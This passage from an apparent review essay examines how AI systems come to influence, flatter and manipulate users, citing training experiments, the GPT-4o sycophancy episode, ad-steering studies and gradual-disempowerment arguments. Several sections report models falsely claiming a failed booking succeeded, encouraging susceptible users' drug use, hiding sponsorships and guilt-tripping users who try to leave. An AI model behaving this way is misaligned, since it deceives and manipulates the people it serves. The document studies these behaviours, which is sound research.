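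The market selects among companies much as population-based training selected among learners in Krueger's experiments. That makes it hard for one company to solve the problem by changing its own chatbot's reward, because the reformed chatbot may lose its users to the others. Market selection also blurs the boundary between this view and functional accounts of manipulation. If flattery is common because flattering products survived, then it has a function in the market even where no training process rewarded it. This makes Allen Wood's claim that markets can manipulate without a manipulator seem more plausible, though the example depends entirely on the assumption that flattery keeps people using a product.

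*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process for culture as a whole. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and some spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses. In the past, the harm they could do was limited because a community that adopted ruinous beliefs tended to fail, and the beliefs disappeared with it. AI can produce and test new variants much faster than people can learn to resist them, and it can keep spreading an idea that has ruined the people who held it.

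A 2025 reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points to a pressure in the other direction. People whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose products that help them will do well, and others will copy them. This pressure may work against harms that are easy to see, but the argument is less reassuring about an assistant that makes its users slightly overconfident, since confident people often look as if they are doing well.

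### Institutions that stop needing people

The second route is the main subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has historically given them a reason to educate and listen to their citizens.

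If AI does the work, this second reason weakens. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies can ignore its citizens without losing income, and a strike is no threat to a firm with no staff. No one has to plan this, because each firm or ministry replaces people when the alternative is cheaper or better. Those that refuse lose out to those that don't. Companies that grow rich in this way can also influence the laws that might have restrained them. According to the paper, the eventual loss of human influence is likely to be effectively irreversible.

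The indispensable supplier is an early and mild case of this. A school can credibly threaten to leave its supplier only while it still employs teachers who can plan a course by themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same spiral in government. Officials treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, which leaves people less able to exercise it and makes bypassing it still more sensible. In the end, citizens keep their votes and formal authority but lose their actual power. An institution can avoid this spiral by paying for skills it rarely uses, but it has to notice the problem while it still has someone who can teach them.

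Effects on individual users may also spread to institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, competition will favour them even if their work expresses values that people working without AI wouldn't have endorsed.

These arguments are about what could happen, and critics dispute several of the steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, so the likely result is extreme inequality, with a small number of owners and officials still firmly in charge. For the elite to lose control as well, it argues, AI systems would probably have to be working against human interests, which is a different and more familiar danger. It adds that a gradual process gives people time to respond.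 This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity loses power, but the majority would still lose it, including the schools.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological objection that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. As a result, they describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects serious social conflict well before the end of the scenario. Kulveit and his co-authors discuss resistance but expect competition to wear it down. Resistance has both succeeded and failed many times in the past, so Jedlička's point is a stronger reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth than to think that people would win.

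People can also be dependent without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the aims, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment means losing that ability, and the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way of getting it back. A useful test in the supplier case is whether the schools, acting together or through their government, could still change the arrangement.

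The structural worry is also distinct from the worry about manipulation, though one system may raise both. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) distinguishes two ways that relying on an AI adviser can affect a person. In one, she keeps her goals but becomes less able to achieve them by her own choices. In the other, the relationship changes what she wants, and she is free to pursue the wrong thing. The paper's formal model covers only the first. Measuring people's satisfaction might detect the first problem but could easily miss the second.

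### Wrongdoers and large institutions

One objection to the structural view is that it excuses individuals. A manager who skipped a safety test could say that competition made him do it. The worry is reasonable, and in the flattering assistant case a purely structural description would omit the most useful fact, that the developer had no test for flattery and released the model anyway. But structural critics can accept that individuals also do wrong. Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage* claims only that the wrongs of a structure can't be fully reduced to the wrongs of the agents in it. It illustrates this with Jean Renoir's anti-war film, in which decent men on both sides end up as each other's captors. Gädeke thinks that looking only for culprits is more dangerous than looking only at structure, because critics who do so will treat domination as an anomaly even when it pervades a society.

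The other objection is that structural criticism condemns every large institution. Any water company, court or national railway has power over people who can't easily avoid it. Theorists of domination call this the problem of "cheap domination". If domination is everywhere and unavoidable, there is no point in complaining about it. Keith Dowding noticed that a group of people could always gang up to stop someone from doing something. Lovett answers that a group dominates only if its members are already organised to act together, or are about to be. A professor needn't fear that her students will drive her out of the room, but a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant can expect the diners and staff to unite against him.

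A single institution needs a different answer, because a company is already organised. Gädeke mentions judges, whose power is entirely structural but isn't dominating if there are effective controls on it. A water company has a great deal of power but little discretion if a regulator sets its prices and it can't cut off a customer on a whim. The indispensable supplier differs from the water company in lacking such limits, not in its size.

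Controls give power to whoever enforces them, though, and Benn and Lazar admit that this applies to their own proposals. Keeping people's data away from the state means trusting technology companies with it, and making feeds less harmful means letting somebody decide what is good for people to see. They don't want companies to have that authority, they want governments to have it even less, and they call this an impasse.

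## Do AI systems learn to manipulate when nobody asks them to?

The flattering assistant and the video feed would be less worrying if real training never produced similar behaviour. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in laboratory training runs, released products and records of real conversations. The system's instructions matter in each case, because a chatbot that misleads people when told to shows only that it is able to.

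### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a setup very close to the flattering assistant. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. These users gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, without anyone telling it to influence users.

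In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea anyway. In another setting, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared in larger models from another family.

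The researchers had set up the users to reward bad answers, which could have explained the results. They therefore repeated the drug-taking setting with a mixed population in which most users rated answers sensibly. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, and it encouraged their drug-taking while giving everyone else proper advice. This model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before the training.

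Two remedies did less than the researchers expected. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This improved the model's scores on the tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Second, they had another model remove conversations that looked harmful before training on the rest. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch.

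Williams and colleagues also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This looks like an intention to manipulate users for their own benefit, though the researchers warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

These experiments show that a standard kind of training can produce manipulative tactics that nobody asked for. They can't show how many real users rate answers as the simulated users did, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Experiments by Wen and co-authors, which Williams and colleagues discuss, provide some support. They used real people as evaluators, and training on human feedback led models to mislead them about whether answers were correct. However, contrary to one prediction of the incentive approach, training over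 conversations of up to ten turns produced no more harm than training over one or two, perhaps because training on longer conversations was unstable.

### The GPT-4o episode

Five months later, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The reward for thumbs-up ratings was one of several changes. OpenAI had reasons to think it would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

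OpenAI's tests failed to catch the model's sycophancy partly because of what they measured. Before the release, the company let a small number of users try the model and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI did not yet treat personality problems as grounds for stopping one. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it, and they were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

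The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of it, and on Monday it restored the old version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is the best real example of a developer producing influence that it didn't want, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't include a comparison of versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal. The flattery could have come mainly from that signal, from one of the other changes, or from their combination.

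### Flattery that was there already

Three studies from autumn 2026 suggest that training on people's preferences explains at most part of why language models flatter. Many researchers have assumed that this training causes the flattery because people prefer to be flattered.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three models whose developers had published a saved copy from each stage of training. One test covers personal advice and measures how often a model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts a questionable framing of the problem. The average rates, in per cent, were as follows.

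| Model | After learning from general text | After example answers | After preference training | As released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before preference training. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models agreed with users' opinions and whether they gave up correct answers under pressure. Across all nine comparisons, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest late increases came after preference training had ended. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a stage that rewards answers whose correctness can be checked, so the increase is hard to attribute to anyone's approval.

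This is good evidence for imitation as a cause, but it doesn't rule out approval ratings. Developers often take their example answers from existing models. If those models flatter because an earlier developer trained them on approval, a new model can learn to flatter by copying them. One round of preference training also differs from repeatedly retraining a chatbot on its own users' ratings, as Williams and colleagues did.

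Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved copies from 30 model lineages. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict for it, then had a user disagree without offering new evidence. To account for models that would change their verdict anyway, they compared the result with how the model responded to a neutral remark from the user.

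In most lineages, the models already gave way to users before developers trained them to be assistants. That later training made some models more likely to give way and others less, with a median change of 0.11 in the probability of switching verdicts. But which questions a particular model gave way on was mostly determined late in training. For Tülu 3 8B, using the copy saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions would sway the released model. Using a different model built from the same starting point removed only 19%. Two assistants can therefore give way equally often on average but on different questions, and so fail different users.

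People's preferences are also less one-sided than the usual explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. In the three collections of human judgements they graded, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often most popular where it was appropriate. But when users made unsound moral claims, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

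Developers now often use a language model as the judge during training, and this can encourage flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play those qualities down. The researchers didn't ask for flattery, but they picked values that seemed likely to encourage it. Values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

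### Goals that come from a prompt

A company that deploys a model can give it a goal in its instructions, as in the case of the sponsored answer. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models from different developers in 13,590 scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether they permitted or forbade manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how useful manipulation would be. The models learned nothing during the tests, so the results show how finished models respond to incentives, not how training changes them.

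In a bargaining game, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. An agent could gain by exaggerating, but in some rounds the researchers subtracted a penalty for it. When the penalty clearly outweighed the gain, five of the six models almost stopped lying, while the sixth, Llama 3.3, hardly changed. On a standardised scale of how strongly behaviour responds to an incentive, the average was 0.250 in this game and 0.181 in a committee task where the incentive also changed what the model could win. The averages were between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four tasks, where the prompt only put more emphasis on a goal the model already had.

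The results from Zaman and colleagues suggest that real penalties can affect a model's behaviour a great deal, while a sentence about performance often doesn't. Their conclusion that merely stating an incentive has no real effect is too strong. In a task where a model sorted someone's email and a hidden instruction discouraged it from passing on certain complaints, the average response was 0.079, but this combined values near zero for some models with about 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. They also say that the sizes of these responses aren't directly comparable between tasks, which weakens their comparison.

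Usefulness mattered more in other tasks. When models played a salesperson answering factual questions, the best predictor of misleading answers was whether the product had defects that an honest answer would reveal. No model was generally manipulative. The average correlation between the models' rankings on different tasks was 0.055, so a developer can learn little about how manipulative its model will be in sales from how manipulative it is in debates.

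Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes closer to separating instructed from uninstructed manipulation. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in two versions of the conversation. In one, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive people or make things up.

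In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal of winning people over. So a model with that goal will sometimes try to frighten people or make them feel guilty without being told to. But the study had no condition in which the model talked to people without a goal, so it didn't measure how often this happens unprompted. The eight tactics also didn't include flattery, the behaviour for which there is most evidence elsewhere.

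Using more of these tactics didn't reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. On supplements, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely than those who read the cards to become more convinced. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, but this is a correlation, and the model may have used them when it was already failing to persuade.

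### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the comparisons used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a quarrel. According to the 2025 preprint, when the forum had decided that the writer was at fault, the models said otherwise in 51% of cases.

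In one experiment on the effects of such answers, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models and the other not sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other version. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again. A developer choosing between the two versions by users' ratings would have chosen the one that made people less willing to make amends.

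Someone asked for the flattery in this experiment, so it concerns the effects of sycophancy and not its origin. It also compares two chatbots with each other, so the gap could have arisen because one made people more stubborn, the other made them humbler, or both. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) included a control group, and its results fit the explanation that the less flattering chatbot made people humbler. Ordinary chats moved people who leaned one way back towards the middle, while more sycophantic chats had no clear effect in either direction. If this holds more widely, one harm of flattery is that people miss a correction they would otherwise have had.

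*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is more directly relevant because it tested a popular chatbot's default behaviour. In this 2026 experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule with the chatbot's help. They became more confident but got no closer to the right answer, much as they did when the researchers gave them only evidence that confirmed their guesses. An assistant can therefore mislead people without saying anything false, if it keeps agreeing that their examples fit the rule.

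Evidence about longer use is scarcer and mixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of them lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI made people feel good at the time, but over the three weeks they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. By the end they were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family. But *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and co-authors that found no significant effect from the kinds of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

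### Real conversations

Laboratory studies can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they wouldn't endorse.

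Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 a day. Milder cases were much more frequent in some areas, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle raised at least moderate concern. Claude usually distorted users' view of reality by validating what they already believed, and seldom by making things up. In some conversations it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and the user built further suspicions on each confirmation.

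Anthropic had not told Claude to do this, but users often more or less had, by asking whether they were right, whether a partner was abusive, or exactly what to write to someone. So "uninstructed" can mean only that the developer gave no instruction. It is also uncertain how many of these people came to believe something false, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. They found clear signs of it in 0.048% of conversations.

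In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Users therefore seem to penalize the harms they notice and overlook or even reward the others, as the account of the flattering assistant predicts.

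But people who want validation may be easier to please whatever answer they get, and the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more critical reply. They also tested a preference model, which predicts human judgements and supplies a reward in training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out bad answers, had Claude write 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick among them. This didn't change the share of harmful replies much. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore look like a riskier reward than a preference model trained on several qualities, which is consistent with OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

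Troubling conversations were also more common in the rated sample in late 2025 than a year earlier. The researchers can't tell why, because the models had changed, but the people who left ratings and what they were willing to confide may have changed too.

### Experiments on feeds

Recommender systems are older than chatbots, and researchers have tested them on more people. In a 2023 experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and his co-authors randomly assigned American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine. Users who switched away from it didn't move back, perhaps because they kept following activist accounts they had found through it. Neither switch significantly affected which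 party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and his co-authors reported in *Science* that they had used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Moving hostile political posts down the feed made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel colder by a similar amount. The reordering also affected how angry and sad people felt. But the researchers decided which posts to move, so the experiment doesn't show that any platform's algorithm has learned to change people's feelings.

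In the largest test of switching the algorithm off, Andrew Guess and his co-authors worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different posts, but their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party didn't change significantly. An earlier and much-criticised Facebook experiment, which Adam Kramer and two co-authors published in 2014, altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds and produced only tiny changes in the words they used.

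The null result from 2020 is strong evidence that feeds don't quickly transform their users. It is weaker evidence that feeds have no influence, because participants had already spent years with Meta's algorithm before the experiment. If the results from X are typical, removing an algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effects. The experiment also couldn't detect changes in what politicians and newspapers post to suit the algorithm, because everyone else on Facebook and Instagram kept their usual feed.

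These experiments don't show why a feed ranks posts as it does. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because they changed users in ways that kept them on the platform, because users already liked such posts, or for some other reason. Only the first explanation would make it a real example of the two-video feed that learns to hook people.

### Separating influence from imitation and chance

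It is also hard to tell why a chatbot manipulates. A model may flatter because flattery changed people in ways that earned reward, because it copied flattering text, or because of some accident of training, and all of these can be true of one model. Comparing copies saved at different stages of training shows when a behaviour appeared, but a stage can contain more than one cause. Huang and Cai's finding that related models give way on different questions might reflect what each developer rewarded, or it might partly be luck. To find out, someone would have to repeat the same training several times and see how much the results differ.

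A better experiment would start with one model that has learned from example answers but not from ratings. Any flattery at that point comes from what it has copied. The researchers would then make many copies and let each talk to real people about questions with known answers, such as the rule-discovery task. They would train some copies on the users' ratings and others on the same ratings shuffled at random among the answers, so that the ratings no longer depended on behaviour. If the copies trained on genuine ratings became more flattering than the others, and this difference was larger than the differences among copies trained in the same way, the reward must have contributed.

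That still wouldn't show that the model had been rewarded for changing people, because users may simply enjoy praise. To test this, another group of users would learn the right answer after talking to the model but before rating it. If copies trained on these ratings flattered users much less, the model would have been rewarded for giving users false confidence, as in the case of the man with the café whose plans the assistant praised. If the copies flattered users just as much, the reward more likely came from users' enjoyment of praise, and any false confidence would be a side effect.

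Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeatedly retraining a model on real people is expensive and, in conversations about drugs or violence, hard to justify ethically. Having real people play a guessing game with the model would avoid most of the ethical problems, but it wouldn't show whether people respond the same way to questions about their marriage or savings.

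## What developers' revenue and market position do to users' choices

A developer can also change what people choose without rewarding its model for affecting them. It may sell advertising, earn more when customers keep coming back, or run a list from which millions of people pick a product. People at the company make these business decisions, but it takes evidence to tell how much of the resulting influence they chose and how much followed from the company's size or how it earns money.

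### A request to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington ran an experiment that closely resembles the sponsored answer, described in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). They had 23 language models act as a company's flight-booking assistant. In its standing instructions, the company suggested, but didn't require, that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model had information on two suitable flights, a cheap one from an airline that paid no commission and a sponsor's flight that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

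Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

The users' messages also contained hints about how well off they were. On average, the models recommended the sponsor 64.1% of the time to users who seemed rich and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the widest gaps, recommending the sponsor to rich users 74% of the time. For poor users, the paper reports 27% in one place and 0% in another, but only 0% fits the model's overall average. The company had asked for sales to go to its sponsors, but the difference by income came from the models.

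To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted this formula to each model's recommendations:

$$P(\text{sponsor}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here $c_n$ and $c_s$ are the prices of the ordinary and the sponsored flight, $w$ is the user's wealth, $r$ is the commission rate, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A high $\alpha$ means the model tends to recommend the sponsored flight whatever the circumstances. A high $\beta$ means it does so less often when the extra cost is large compared with the user's wealth, and a high $\gamma$ means it does so more often when the company stands to earn more.

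Almost all the models had a moderate or high $\alpha$, and most responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was much less consistent. A sentence asking the model to favour sponsors therefore seems to have affected recommendations more than the size of the commission did, although a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to do so more often.

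In another test, the user asked for a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when the models brought up the sponsor's flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsor's flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

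In the most troubling result, nine of ten models recommended payday lenders more than 60% of the time when users in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Payday loans are short-term loans at very high interest that can trap borrowers in debt. The models had instructions to promote well-known payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at most 1% of the time, so the instructions allowed the other models to refuse too.

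If a company gave its assistant such instructions, the extra sales would hardly be an accident. But the company wouldn't have chosen which customers overpaid or which facts the model left out, and it might not have been able to control either. When the researchers told the models whose interests to serve, many adjusted, but few put the customer first every time. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsor in more than 90% of trials even when told to consider only the customer. A developer could therefore sell sponsored answers without ever deciding to hide information from customers, and its assistant might still hide it most of the time.

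### Ads in chatbots today

Wu and colleagues wrote their own instructions, and the companies behind the largest chatbots say they handle advertising differently. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October the ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT had an audience of over 1.2 billion people a week. The computer scientists Brian Tang and Kang Shin note in *Inside Retail* that OpenAI has promised not to let ads alter the chatbot's replies.

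*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared AI companies' advertising policies in May. ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to people on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. Microsoft's Copilot also keeps ads separate from its answers. Google places ads above and below the AI-written summaries on its search page, and in some countries inside them. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads for them on its other platforms. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisers' influence. The paper found no product whose public documentation describes an open auction for ad placements inside the text of an answer.

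An ad below an answer can change what someone buys without changing the advice. The companies behind the largest chatbots say they don't let advertisers influence the answers themselves, though they could.

Revenue puts pressure on that separation. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after their launch. In November 2026, AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reported a small change in OpenAI's shopping documentation. The old text promised that ChatGPT selected products independently and that OpenAI's partnerships did not influence the results. The new text still says that the results aren't ads, but it drops the promise about partnerships. The new wording would allow paid recommendations, but it isn't evidence that anyone now pays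 for them.

Google has moved in the same direction. In March it was showing no ads to people who connected their personal apps to AI Mode, its conversational search, but it has since begun testing ads for them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Dergarabedian (2026) reports in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* that Google is also preparing ads for conversations in its Gemini app to make up for slower growth in its advertising business. Managers chose each of these steps to raise revenue and didn't have to decide what any user should buy, but the steps bring paid advertising closer to the AI's recommendations.

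Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had already built a chatbot that combined the two. They asked 179 people to do everyday tasks with it, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group saw no ads. For the others, the software guessed each person's interests from the conversation, randomly picked a relevant product and had the model work it into the reply. Some of these people also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an ad.

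About half the people who had the label didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. Of the six versions tested, people rated a GPT-4o version with hidden ads the most credible and helpful. This may simply be because advice seems more concrete when it names a particular app or website. When participants learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative and intrusive.

The groups were small, with roughly 60 people each, and the chatbot advertised in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant, probably more often than a company would risk. Still, the ratings connect advertising with the flattering assistant. A developer that put ads into its answers and kept training the model on users' approval could end up rewarding the ads that users failed to recognise, even if no one wanted them hidden.

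### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companies earn more from subscriptions and advertising when people stay, so they have a reason to prolong conversations. Designers call features that work against the user "dark patterns". For *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, who co-wrote a taxonomy of dark patterns in chatbots. The taxonomy includes extracting personal data, pressing people to pay, and creating a sense of intimacy that keeps them talking. Luria counts as a dark pattern any interaction that nudges users in a direction that "prioritizes company interest". This definition doesn't require a designer to have intended the nudge.

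Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, whom Karpas also interviewed, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. These apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. His team looked at five popular ones, including Replika and Character.AI, and found that they answered a goodbye with emotional manipulation nearly 40% of the time. Some replies made the user feel guilty, with lines such as "I exist solely for you". Others described the companion physically holding the user back, or hinted that the user was about to miss something.

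The tactics kept people talking much longer after they had said goodbye, and led them to send more and longer messages. Hinting that the user would miss something was the most effective. Making the user feel guilty and pretending to use force also prolonged conversations, but less, perhaps because people recognised these tactics and resisted.

It is much less clear who chose these replies. As with flattery, the cause could be an instruction, a reward for longer conversations, or imitation, in this case of clingy lovers in romantic fiction. Finding that a tactic keeps people talking doesn't show which explanation is right. If the most effective tactics became more common from one version of an app to the next while the less effective ones disappeared, that would be one sign that an incentive was shaping the replies.

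A few extra messages also don't amount to addiction. The experiment measured the end of a conversation, and someone who stays ten minutes longer one night may still quit the app a week later. De Freitas told Karpas that his team had earlier found that companions made people feel less lonely, so a company that removed every reason to linger might also lose some of that benefit for users.

Users don't always notice subtler manipulative tactics. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. Participants readily spotted a chatbot that claimed false authority, invaded their privacy or seemed to be selling something. They often mistook flattery, politeness and long-windedness for ordinary helpfulness, and a few preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising it, because it was comforting or entertaining.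 The study shows that people can miss these tactics, but its sample is too small to show how often they do.

### Measuring the power of a platform

So far the influence has depended on what a chatbot writes. A company in a strong enough position can also move people just by rearranging what they see. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this. A firm's performative power is how far it could change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm:

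$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{f})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $f$ is any change the firm could make. For each person $i$, $z_i$ is what she does now, $z_i^{f}$ is what she would do after change $f$, and $d$ measures the difference between the two. Taking the $\sup$ over $f$ gives the effect of the change that would alter people's behavior most.

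Suppose 40 of 100 shoppers buy kettle A when an assistant lists it first. If the assistant listed kettle B first, 19 of them would buy B instead, and nobody else would change. Counting 1 for each person who switches, the assistant's power with respect to this one change is 19/100, or 0.19. If instead 10 people switched away from kettle A and 10 others switched to it, sales of A would stay the same, but the assistant's power would be 20/100, or 0.2, because the measure counts the people who change, not the net effect on sales.

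Performative power measures what a firm *could* do, so a firm can have a lot of it and never use it, as with Pettit's idea of domination. Measuring it also requires no information about anyone's aims.

Hardt and colleagues connect this power to the incentive to make users easier to predict. They prove that a firm's performative power sets an upper limit on what it can gain from steering people this way. A small video site would achieve little by trying to make its users' tastes more predictable, so it may as well learn what they already like. A dominant site can gain enough from changing those tastes to justify the effort. Because of the platform's structural advantage, video makers may also change the length and subject of their videos to suit its predictions without being asked.

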